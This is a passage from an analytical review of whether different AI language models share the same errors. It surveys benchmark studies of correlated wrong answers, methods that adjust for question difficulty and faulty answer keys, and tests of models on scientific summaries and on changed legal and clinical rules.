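
Hedden and Raghavan (2026) cite the limit in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a broader defence of monoculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They first address the common complaint that a shared algorithm can shut someone out of every job. They reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. If the first firm ranks a candidate second, the next may well hire them. They concede that this reply fails when several selectors can choose the same person, as with film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. The same is true of dates, since all twenty publishers can print 30 September, so that 30 June appears nowhere.

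Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the argument from independence applies better to publishing. They point out that people's errors are correlated too. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Similarly, twenty writers working from one press release would hardly be independent. A shared model should be compared with how those writers would actually have worked without it. If they would all have copied the same summary, the model may have done readers little harm.

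They also argue that firms have a motive to look for information their competitors lack. If everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm can gain by finding and hiring the good candidates that algorithm overlooks. A monoculture therefore lasts only if it is accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. It is less clear whether publishers have such a motive.

A shared algorithm can also combine the estimates of many separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates under three systems. In ordinary monoculture all firms shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, in polyculture each firm had its own, and in "ensemble monoculture" all firms used the average of those separate estimates. The ensemble picked the best candidates, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture further back. Under polyculture each firm uses only a small part of what the firms collectively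 know, while every decision under the ensemble uses all of it. Building an ensemble can be expensive, though, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining the opinions of every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Pooling answers could help publishers if their sources erred independently. Suppose five publishers have independent sources that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Someone who reads a single article gets 80% accuracy if each publisher prints its own source's answer, and 94% if all five print the majority answer. Printing the majority answer doesn't reduce average accuracy for someone who reads all five.

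The second reader cannot tell how many sources agreed. Agreement among all five sources makes an answer 1,024 times more likely than the alternative, while a three-to-two split makes it only four times more likely, but the reader sees five identical articles in both cases. Publishers could solve this by printing the split. Pooling would not solve the deadline case, because all three models would give 30 September.

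### Isolated groups find the better option more often

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection concerns learning over time. Suppose people arrive one after another and choose between two options, each with an unknown success rate. Everyone picks the option with the better record so far, and nobody tries the other just to learn about it. If the option with the higher success rate has an unlucky start, people may abandon it for good and never gather the evidence that would correct its record.

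Hedden and Raghavan compare two ways of sharing information. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier choices and results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups, each of which sees only its own history plus a small initial sample shared by all groups. At the end, an observer collects all the results and tries to identify the better option. They prove that, over a long enough run, the observer is more likely to fail under monoculture.

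Suppose that, given the initial sample, a group has probability w of settling permanently on the worse option. Under monoculture there is only one group, so the observer fails with probability w in the long run. If there are several isolated groups and some settle on each option, the observer eventually has enough data on both to tell which is better. In the long run, the observer therefore fails only if every group settles on the worse option, which has probability at most wᵏ with k groups. If w is 20%, having three groups instead of one reduces the risk from 20% to at most 0.8%. In simulations with 1,000 time steps, the observer also failed less often when there were more groups.

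Hiring limits this problem, since firms that agree on the best candidate must still try others. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated repeated hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, polyculture did better than ordinary monoculture. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information made much better hires than either, and an outside observer learned about as much from it as from polyculture. But part of the ensemble's success may come from firms having to try lower-ranked candidates. Publishers don't have to try other options, so their situation is closer to that of the theorem, where anyone can choose any option.

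Suppose publishers are choosing between two AI tools, and each article shows whether the tool got the rule right. If they all follow one shared record, a few early mistakes could lead them to drop the better tool, while separate groups might keep both in use long enough for someone to compare them. The comparison with slot machines has weak points. A slot machine shows its result at once, but a publisher may never learn that a date was wrong, and click counts won't reveal it. The theorem also concerns the long run, whereas most explanations of a rule may appear within weeks. And the benefit goes to an observer who pools the evidence, while readers whose own publisher settled on the worse tool keep getting its mistakes.

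Isolating groups also helps less when they all start with the same misleading evidence. If that evidence makes each group 95% likely to settle on the worse option, three isolated groups will all do so 86% of the time. An outdated proposal that dominates every developer's training data could have this effect.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pure monoculture would explore as little as their model assumes. Search engines and other platforms deliberately show some results they rate lower, to learn about them. A little variety in what people want, or a few users who ignore the recommendation, can also produce enough evidence. In publishing, an editor who regularly consults the official text would serve the same purpose.

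### Do publishers gain by being right alone?

Much of the defence of monoculture rests on competition, which Raghavan (2024) examines in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*. In the paper's model, producers use an AI tool to make content, and each earns less from an item if others produce the same one. Suppose there are two producers and two possible items, worth 3 and 2, and producers who choose the same item split its value. Without competition, both would always make the first item. With competition, in equilibrium each makes the first item 80% of the time, but total value would be highest if each made it 60% of the time. Raghavan proved more generally that more competition leads to more variety, but still less than would be best for everyone.

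To test the model, Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name things like a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The experiment used a milder rule that split points between players who matched. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone, and Phi 3.5 only 68%. With enough competitors, Phi did better than Llama because it had a larger range of valid answers. Adjusting Llama's settings made its answers more varied, but much of the added variety came from wrong answers.

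Rewording the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Raghavan ran each model with 33 combinations of prompt and randomness setting, and a standard clustering method sorted the results perfectly by model, even though some prompts asked for answers that nobody else would think of. This suggests that twenty publishers using one model, each with its own prompt, would still get similar answers, although very detailed prompts might make the answers differ more.

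Unlike a Scattergories prompt, which has many valid answers, a filing rule has one deadline. Competition gives publishers a reason to choose different topics, angles and examples, but no reason to print different dates if readers can tell which date is right. If readers can't tell and take agreement as confirmation, publishers may even have an incentive to print a common but wrong date, because it looks reliable and the correct one looks careless. Raghavan's model excludes this case because it assumes that resembling competitors hurts a producer.

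Suppose twenty publishers normally divide their readers equally, and the model they all use is wrong on 2% of claims. A fifth of readers check the official rule and then go to a publisher that has it right, while the rest trust the majority. On a claim that the model gets wrong, the only publisher to check the rule attracts 20% of readers, compared with 4% if it had printed the common error. Since it can't know in advance which claims are wrong, it has to check them all. Averaged over every claim, it gains about 6% of an article's normal audience. By this rough calculation, checking pays only if it costs less than those extra readers are worth.

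A second publisher that started checking would split those readers with the first and gain only about 2%. On these invented figures, competition might support only one or two careful publishers out of twenty. One or two could be enough for a reader who happens to find one of them and takes the disagreement seriously. If fewer than about 5% of readers checked the rule, even the first publisher to check would lose readers by being right.

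Some publishers may not compete in this way. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have no reason to care if their problems resemble other teachers', until someone posts the solutions online. Law firms' client notes may be similar. If a client reads only its own firm's note, the firm loses nothing when nineteen others print the same wrong date, and it can't win new readers by printing the right one. Its incentive to check the date would have to come from elsewhere, such as the risk that a client files three months late.

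## Benchmark studies of whether different models give the same wrong answers

Researchers can test whether models share errors by giving many of them the same questions and comparing the answers. Most of these studies use multiple-choice exams because a computer can mark them and it is clear whether two wrong answers match. This is much harder to decide for two paragraphs of prose.

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33%. The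 rate was higher than random for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

On HELM, a Google model and a model sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two models. A publisher that used Writer's model to check Google's would have learned almost nothing from it.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 60% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 20% each. Two test-takers answering independently would then choose the same wrong option 44% of the time when both are wrong. Tempting options must therefore account for some of the 60% agreement on HELM.

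*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an earlier study, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the exam used for the Hugging Face figures. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, by about three standard deviations for the least similar pair and about thirteen for the median pair. All 37 models missed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions. On those 160, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would give, to 100%. The questions were spread fairly evenly across that range, so comparing several models would have revealed disagreement on many of them.

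Bradley also asked GPT-4o each of nine questions from another test 1,200 times, without the passages needed to answer them. On three of the nine, it gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. By contrast, when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave a different date on each attempt. A list of options may steer a model towards one guess in a way that an open question doesn't.

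### More accurate models agree more

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a pair of models relates to whether they give the same wrong answer, with the other features held constant. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 13 points. Origin mattered more on Hugging Face, where a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

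When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their errors were also correlated. Measured against a person's ratings, the correlation was about 0.65 for an average pair of models and higher for pairs of accurate models. In a simulation where 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.3% would have got no interview.

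Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It corrects for the fact that good models agree a lot simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

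CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly, they would agree on 65.3% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two options don't count as fully disagreeing when their top choices differ.

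Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, the kind writers use.

### Nine models, about two votes

The correlation of 0.39 in the earlier calculations comes from Kohli, who tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct.

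The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of sources. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. The models seem to share a tendency to label pairs as contradictions when people don't.

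Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and estimated that human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison slightly favours people because it uses ten human labels per item but only nine models. With nine labels, the human range would be about 3.9 to 5.5. A bigger problem is that the human majority defines the correct answer. This creates some of the gap, because the models can all be wrong on the same item and the people can't.

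The error correlation between two models from different developers was only about 0.05 lower than between two from the same developer. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates. The errors of fifteen small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme questions. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. In most tests, averaging the models' estimates hardly reduced their bias, though it would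 have reduced it almost fourfold if the errors had been independent. The models wrote numbers instead of choosing from a list, so tempting wrong options can't explain the result.

### Forecasts, and whether people absorb the errors

The first of three studies in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The error in each forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For comparison, the paper cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

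This way of measuring errors exaggerates how much the models have in common, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them each answer 50%, with independent random variation of about ten points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96, even though neither influenced the other and they share no source. The direction of the models' errors is better evidence of what they have in common. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

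The second study tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts shortly before the launch with those from about three months later. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, but it also moved towards the actual outcomes. After adjusting for that, the study found no statistically significant influence from the models.

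The result is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Few forecasters were probably relying on ChatGPT in early 2023, and none could have consulted the three models in the study, which came out later. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and the crowd's forecasts were far more accurate than any of the models'. A writer on a deadline might be more inclined to believe a model.

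The third study tested whether the crowd's biases came to resemble the models' biases across five topics. They were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce, but with only five topics the change could easily be chance. The author suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, twenty writers working without AI would share some of them too.

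### Shared difficulty

Shared difficulty alone can produce a sizeable error correlation. Suppose half the questions on an exam are easy and half are hard, and every model independently misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each model's overall error rate is 30%. Two models are both wrong on 15% of questions, instead of the 9% expected if all questions were equally hard. Their error correlation is 0.30 even though they have no common origin.

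Jo and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method that testing agencies use for school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses them to calculate the probability that a given model gets a given question right. Any correlation left over is agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain. They applied the method to each answer option separately, so it also accounts for tempting wrong answers. This adjustment shrank or reversed much of the excess agreement in the leaderboard data.

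In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a report that credits a bot as co-author, Zinner (2026) applied a similar method to 395 models and 27,842 questions. Only 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, and the median correlation after adjusting for question difficulty was −0.018. These numbers measure different things, so the difference between them means little, but a correlation near zero suggests that difficulty can account for most of the joint failures. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small dependence (0.068) between models from different developers that difficulty didn't explain.

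Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring difficulty differently. Kohli assumed that a pair of sentences was harder the more the hundred people disagreed about it, and sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty. The study then estimated each model's error rates at each level and simulated nine independent models with those rates. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real majority. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of that 22-point shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

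The two methods disagree because they use different sources to estimate difficulty. Item response theory infers it from the models' own failures. Suppose an exam asked for the filing deadline in the invented case. Every model would answer 30 September, so the method would rate the question as extremely hard, and the shared error would disappear from the adjusted figure. But anyone with the final rule in front of them would find the question easy, so by a human standard of difficulty, the models' agreement on the wrong date would stand out.

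Kohli's method has the opposite weakness. Questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, and questions with the same level of human disagreement can still vary a lot in difficulty. Part of the unexplained shortfall could come from difficulty that human disagreement doesn't capture.

Jo and colleagues proved that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties makes the models look independent, so adding detail to the statistical model can't settle whether they are. The results also depend on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the leftover correlations looked like noise, but as they added other companies' models, OpenAI's began to look alike. On the Hugging Face data, models fell into two clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families more than their skill in particular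 subjects. The researchers conclude that this collection contains some real monoculture.

Goel and colleagues argued that difficulty was not a serious problem for their result, since models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This suggests that difficulty doesn't explain why accurate models are more alike. But mixing easy and hard questions can still raise the overall level of similarity, as in the exam with two kinds of question.

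A compliance officer needs to know how often several articles are wrong together, for whatever reason, so the figure that isn't adjusted for question difficulty is the right one. A publisher deciding whether to switch models needs the adjusted figure, to estimate how much of the overlap would remain with a different model. The studies disagree on how much would remain.

### Faulty answer keys

Some of the errors that models share may be correct answers that the exam's answer key marks as wrong. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option and the key marked it as wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

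Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and two models err independently. If each model is truly right 70% of the time, their apparent error correlation is only about 0.05, and when both are marked wrong, they give the same answer 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. If each is truly right 95% of the time, these figures rise to 0.35 and 89%. A few questions with wrong keys can therefore produce the pattern that Kim and Goel found, in which accurate models seem to share more errors, even when the models' real errors are independent.

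Errors in the answer keys probably can't explain most of the older results. The median pair of models in Bradley's data had about 4,600 errors in common, more than a third of the exam, and Bradley notes that the labelled answer is usually correct. The Fermi study flagged 5.5% of its answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

Faulty questions and grading are a much more serious problem for models released in 2026. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions from six physics benchmarks. In the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists checked 152 questions on which graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. The model was actually wrong on only four. In the other 148, the question or its reference answer was faulty, or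 the grader did not recognise a correct answer, for instance because the model had written the same formula in a different form. Any measure of error correlation based on the original marks would have counted mostly errors that the model had not made.

The layout of an exam can also lead models to give the same wrong answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for particular answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options. However, this pattern came mostly from one very small model, and Kohli found that reversing the order of the labels left the error correlation almost unchanged.

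### Similarity in free text

Studies of free-text answers are more relevant here because publishers print explanations. But these studies mostly measure how similar the answers are, and answers can be similar because they are all correct.

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and found that models repeat themselves and also resemble each other. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the Jiang team's test of metaphors about time with 15 newer models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they dispute that the answers form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, which made weavers less common than sculptors and pickpockets. In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang's team had tested, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. So there was one dominant metaphor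 and many rare ones. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the similarity of answers to the same request with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them still passed the original study's threshold for strong similarity. Jiang's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study collected human answers, so it is unclear how much of that excess is unusual.

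Two other studies compared models' writing with human writing. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by ten models resembled each other more than human-written stories did. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) is closer to technical publishing because it examines teaching material. It found that the models covered a narrower range of teaching practices than human experts did. Prompting the models for variety could raise their diversity scores while pushing the material further towards practices that were already too common. A publisher that asks a model for a fresh angle may therefore get the same content in different words.

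Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted factual claims, which bears more directly on shared errors. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways and used another model to break the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that meant the same thing and calculated a diversity score. A model that spread its answers evenly over 1,000 distinct claims would score 1,000, and one that mostly repeated a few of them would score lower.

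In three of the four model families, newer models tended to make more varied claims. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score of the models, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Retrieval raised diversity by about 70% compared with training alone, probably because the search results contained claims that the models wouldn't otherwise have made. The score doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a model that invented more of them would also score higher.

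Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, seem to contradict the rising trend. They compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that answers from different companies' models had grown more alike. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers (0 means identical in meaning) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's real-world requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

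The two findings are compatible because Wright and colleagues measured the variety within each model across many prompts, while Patel and colleagues measured the distance between models answering the same prompt once. Each model could come to produce a wider range of claims while its usual answer moves closer to other models' usual answers. The distance between usual answers probably matters more when twenty publishers each ask for an explanation of the same rule, and it has changed little on realistic requests.

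*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that the better a model's command of a language, the less varied its writing in that language. This fits the multiple-choice finding that accurate models are more alike, although the study can't show that one causes the other.

### Do falling error rates outweigh rising correlation?

If models make fewer mistakes but share more of them, readers could end up better or worse off. No study appears to track both trends in the same models up to 2026, but arithmetic is enough to answer part of the question.

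The table uses invented figures in which the error rate falls while the correlation rises steeply.

| Error rate of each model | Error correlation | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 17.4% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 4.1% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9% | 90% |

Joint failures become much rarer in this example, even though the correlation more than doubles. Once each model errs on fewer than 17.4% of questions, even perfect correlation could not bring joint failures back to their original rate. But a second model also becomes less useful as a check, because the chance that it is right when the first is wrong falls from 42% to 10%.

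Error rates have certainly fallen on exam questions. After Ansari and colleagues repaired or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol answered between 79% and 95% correctly on the six physics benchmarks. It is much less certain that correlation is rising as steeply as in the table. The studies that link accuracy to similarity mostly compare strong and weak models from 2025 or earlier, and faulty answer keys could exaggerate the link. Kohli's tests showed no clear trend with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.39 on the task where the panel was 72% accurate, 0.33 at 89% and 0.44 at 93%.

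The remaining errors can recur when a model is asked the same question again. On the hardest of the corrected physics sets, GPT-5.6-Sol was wrong on 21% of attempts. If each attempt had been an independent draw, it would have failed all four attempts on about 0.2% of questions, but it failed all four on 8.6%. Ansari and colleagues don't report whether it gave the same wrong answer each time, or whether Claude and Gemini failed on the same questions. But on those questions, a writer who checked the model's answer by asking it again would get a second wrong answer.

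## Tests on regulation, science and engineering material

Exams don't test most of what publishers use models for, such as condensing a study, explaining what a rule now requires, or telling readers which software to install. Researchers have tested several models on each of these tasks. Some of the tests show co-failure or shared error. Others show only a shared tendency, meaning that the models err in the same direction, for example by overstating, but nobody has checked whether they err on the same claims.

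### Science: findings stated too broadly

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. It checked whether the summaries turned a result about the people studied into a statement about a whole category, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

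For the 100 full articles, all medical, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. But these experts were specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

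The errors tend to go in the same direction. The table shows how often six models, tested in March 2025, made a medical abstract's conclusions broader or narrower when asked only for a summary.

| Model | Broader (of 100 abstracts) | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 |

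Of the ten models, only the older Claude 2 narrowed conclusions more often than it broadened them.

Peters and Chin-Yee present this as a shared tendency, but their figures also imply that both models failed on some of the same abstracts. Twenty of the 100 abstracts already stated a broad conclusion, which left 80 for a model to broaden. Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of those and ChatGPT-4o 48, so both must have broadened at least 39 of the same ones. Independent errors would have overlapped on about 43, so the two high error rates are enough to explain this minimum overlap without a common cause. It is unknown whether the two models made the same overstatement in those 39.

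Some of these changes are also mild. Changing a paper's statement that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats to "does not" counts as broadening the claim, but few readers would call it an error. Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness to the original and didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026. Instructing the older models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

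One possible reason for the tendency is that models overrate how convincing sweeping claims are. *Generics in science communication* compared how models, scientists and laypeople rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified ones, and the models gave the highest ratings. This result, too, shows only that the models share a tendency.

Models may also leave out the same things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models and experts assess papers on microbes that cause cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with one another about as much as the experts' did. But when asked about a study's limitations, the models tended to name the same weaknesses, while each expert named different ones. For example, twenty articles written with models might all warn of a small sample and all miss a flaw that one expert in three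 would have noticed. The paper doesn't count these omissions as errors, and the limitations the models named may have been sound.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured shared error directly by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three Chinese models on 198 graduate-level science questions and 60 competition mathematics problems. All four models gave the same wrong answer on six of the science questions (3%) and on none of the mathematics problems. The science result is hard to generalise from because the panel's most common answer was right only 37% of the time, which is surprisingly low for these models.

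### Regulation: rules that have changed

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) comes closest to the invented deadline case. Between July and October 2026, Epstein asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. One question concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule, so a reader who compared their answers would not have found the new one.

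When the prompt included the current rule, all 28 models answered correctly, so they could interpret the rule but hadn't recalled it. The test doesn't show whether their training data predated the change or contained more text about the old rule than the new one.

All 28 models also got a question about a code that doctors need for a subsidised medicine wrong, but their answers were spread over all four wrong options. As with the three dissertation titles, this was co-failure without shared error. The models had no old rule to rely on, so they were probably guessing.

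How much this matters depends on what share of wrong answers give old rules, and the evidence conflicts. Epstein tried to trace 571 wrong answers from the ten models tested in July and could classify 153. Of these, 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% matched no rule. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, for instance, eight of the 28 models gave the antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. The 66% may be too high for the full set, because an answer that matches an old rule is probably easier to trace than one that matches nothing.

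Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for 880 amounts, rates and age limits in Norwegian law, each as of a stated date, and found far fewer outdated answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% correctly. Only 6.5% of its answers were values that had applied earlier, while 46.4% were wrong in some other way, mostly numbers that appear nowhere in the provision's recorded history. Many of the questions concern figures that change every year, such as tax rates, and a model asked for one year's amount may mostly be guessing. Nicolaysen doesn't compare the models' wrong answers with each other, but guessed amounts in kroner seem unlikely to match often.

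Nicolaysen also tested whether outdated answers are more common for values that took effect after a model's training data ended. Pooled over five models, they were 17.8 percentage points more common. However, newer values have more predecessors, so a random guess is more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, with a margin of error that included zero. It is therefore plausible but not established that models give old rules because their training data ended before the new ones took effect. The test also left out the 21 usable questions about deadlines, the kind of fact that goes wrong in the invented case.

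### Regulation: dropped exceptions

A model can overlook part of a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. One of Epstein's questions depended on a clause that applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances". With that clause in the prompt, 15 of the 28 models answered correctly, and the other 13 all chose the option stating that no exception applies. Up-to-date training text would not have prevented this shared error. Such errors were unusual, as models got a question wrong both with and without the rule in only 81 of 3,398 cases across the whole test.

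The models also gave instructions where official guidance deliberately gives none, doing so in 82% of their answers to five such questions on immunisation. This shared tendency resembles Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that summaries sometimes made recommendations when the original papers had made none.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested how well seven models judged whether court decisions supported various legal claims. The models often relied on law they had learned in training instead of the decision in the prompt, which suggests another way a supplied text can fail to correct a model. If two models had learned the same outdated law, both could misread the same new document.

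### Regulation: errors in the training text

*TruthfulQA* (2021) was an early attempt to measure how far models learn common falsehoods by imitating human writing. It called these imitative falsehoods and predicted that making models larger was unlikely to fix the problem. The large models of 2021 were much less truthful than people on its questions. The benchmark compares each model's answers with the truth, so it shows a shared tendency to repeat human errors but doesn't measure how often two models repeat the same one.

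The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark. A high score would be hard to interpret anyway, because the questions have been public for five years and models may have learned the answers. *TruthfulQA* also warns that a high score doesn't imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

A more recent test uses officially corrected errors. The European Union sometimes publishes a law with a mistake and later issues a corrigendum, a notice giving the correct text, but the original stays online. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 2,082 such mistakes in a collection of EU law used for training models and found 95.5% of them uncorrected. At least 124 had also been copied onto other web pages, mostly outside the EU's own sites.

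Gracia then put 59 questions about corrected passages to five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba. When a model committed to one version of the law, it chose the mistaken one 45% of the time. All five chose the mistaken version on three questions, one of which concerned plastics that touch food. The law as first published made a safety test optional and the corrected text makes it mandatory, but all five models said it was not mandatory.

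The models made the same error on these three questions, but part of that could be coincidence. Five models guessing at random between two versions would all pick the wrong one once in 32 questions, or about twice in 59. But the models committed to a version in fewer than half of their answers, so chance would produce fewer shared errors than that. Gracia also couldn't show that the training collection caused the mistakes, because a model trained on it preferred the uncorrected passages no more than the model it was built from did. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and an AI model did nearly all of the classifying.

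### How often models get the law wrong together

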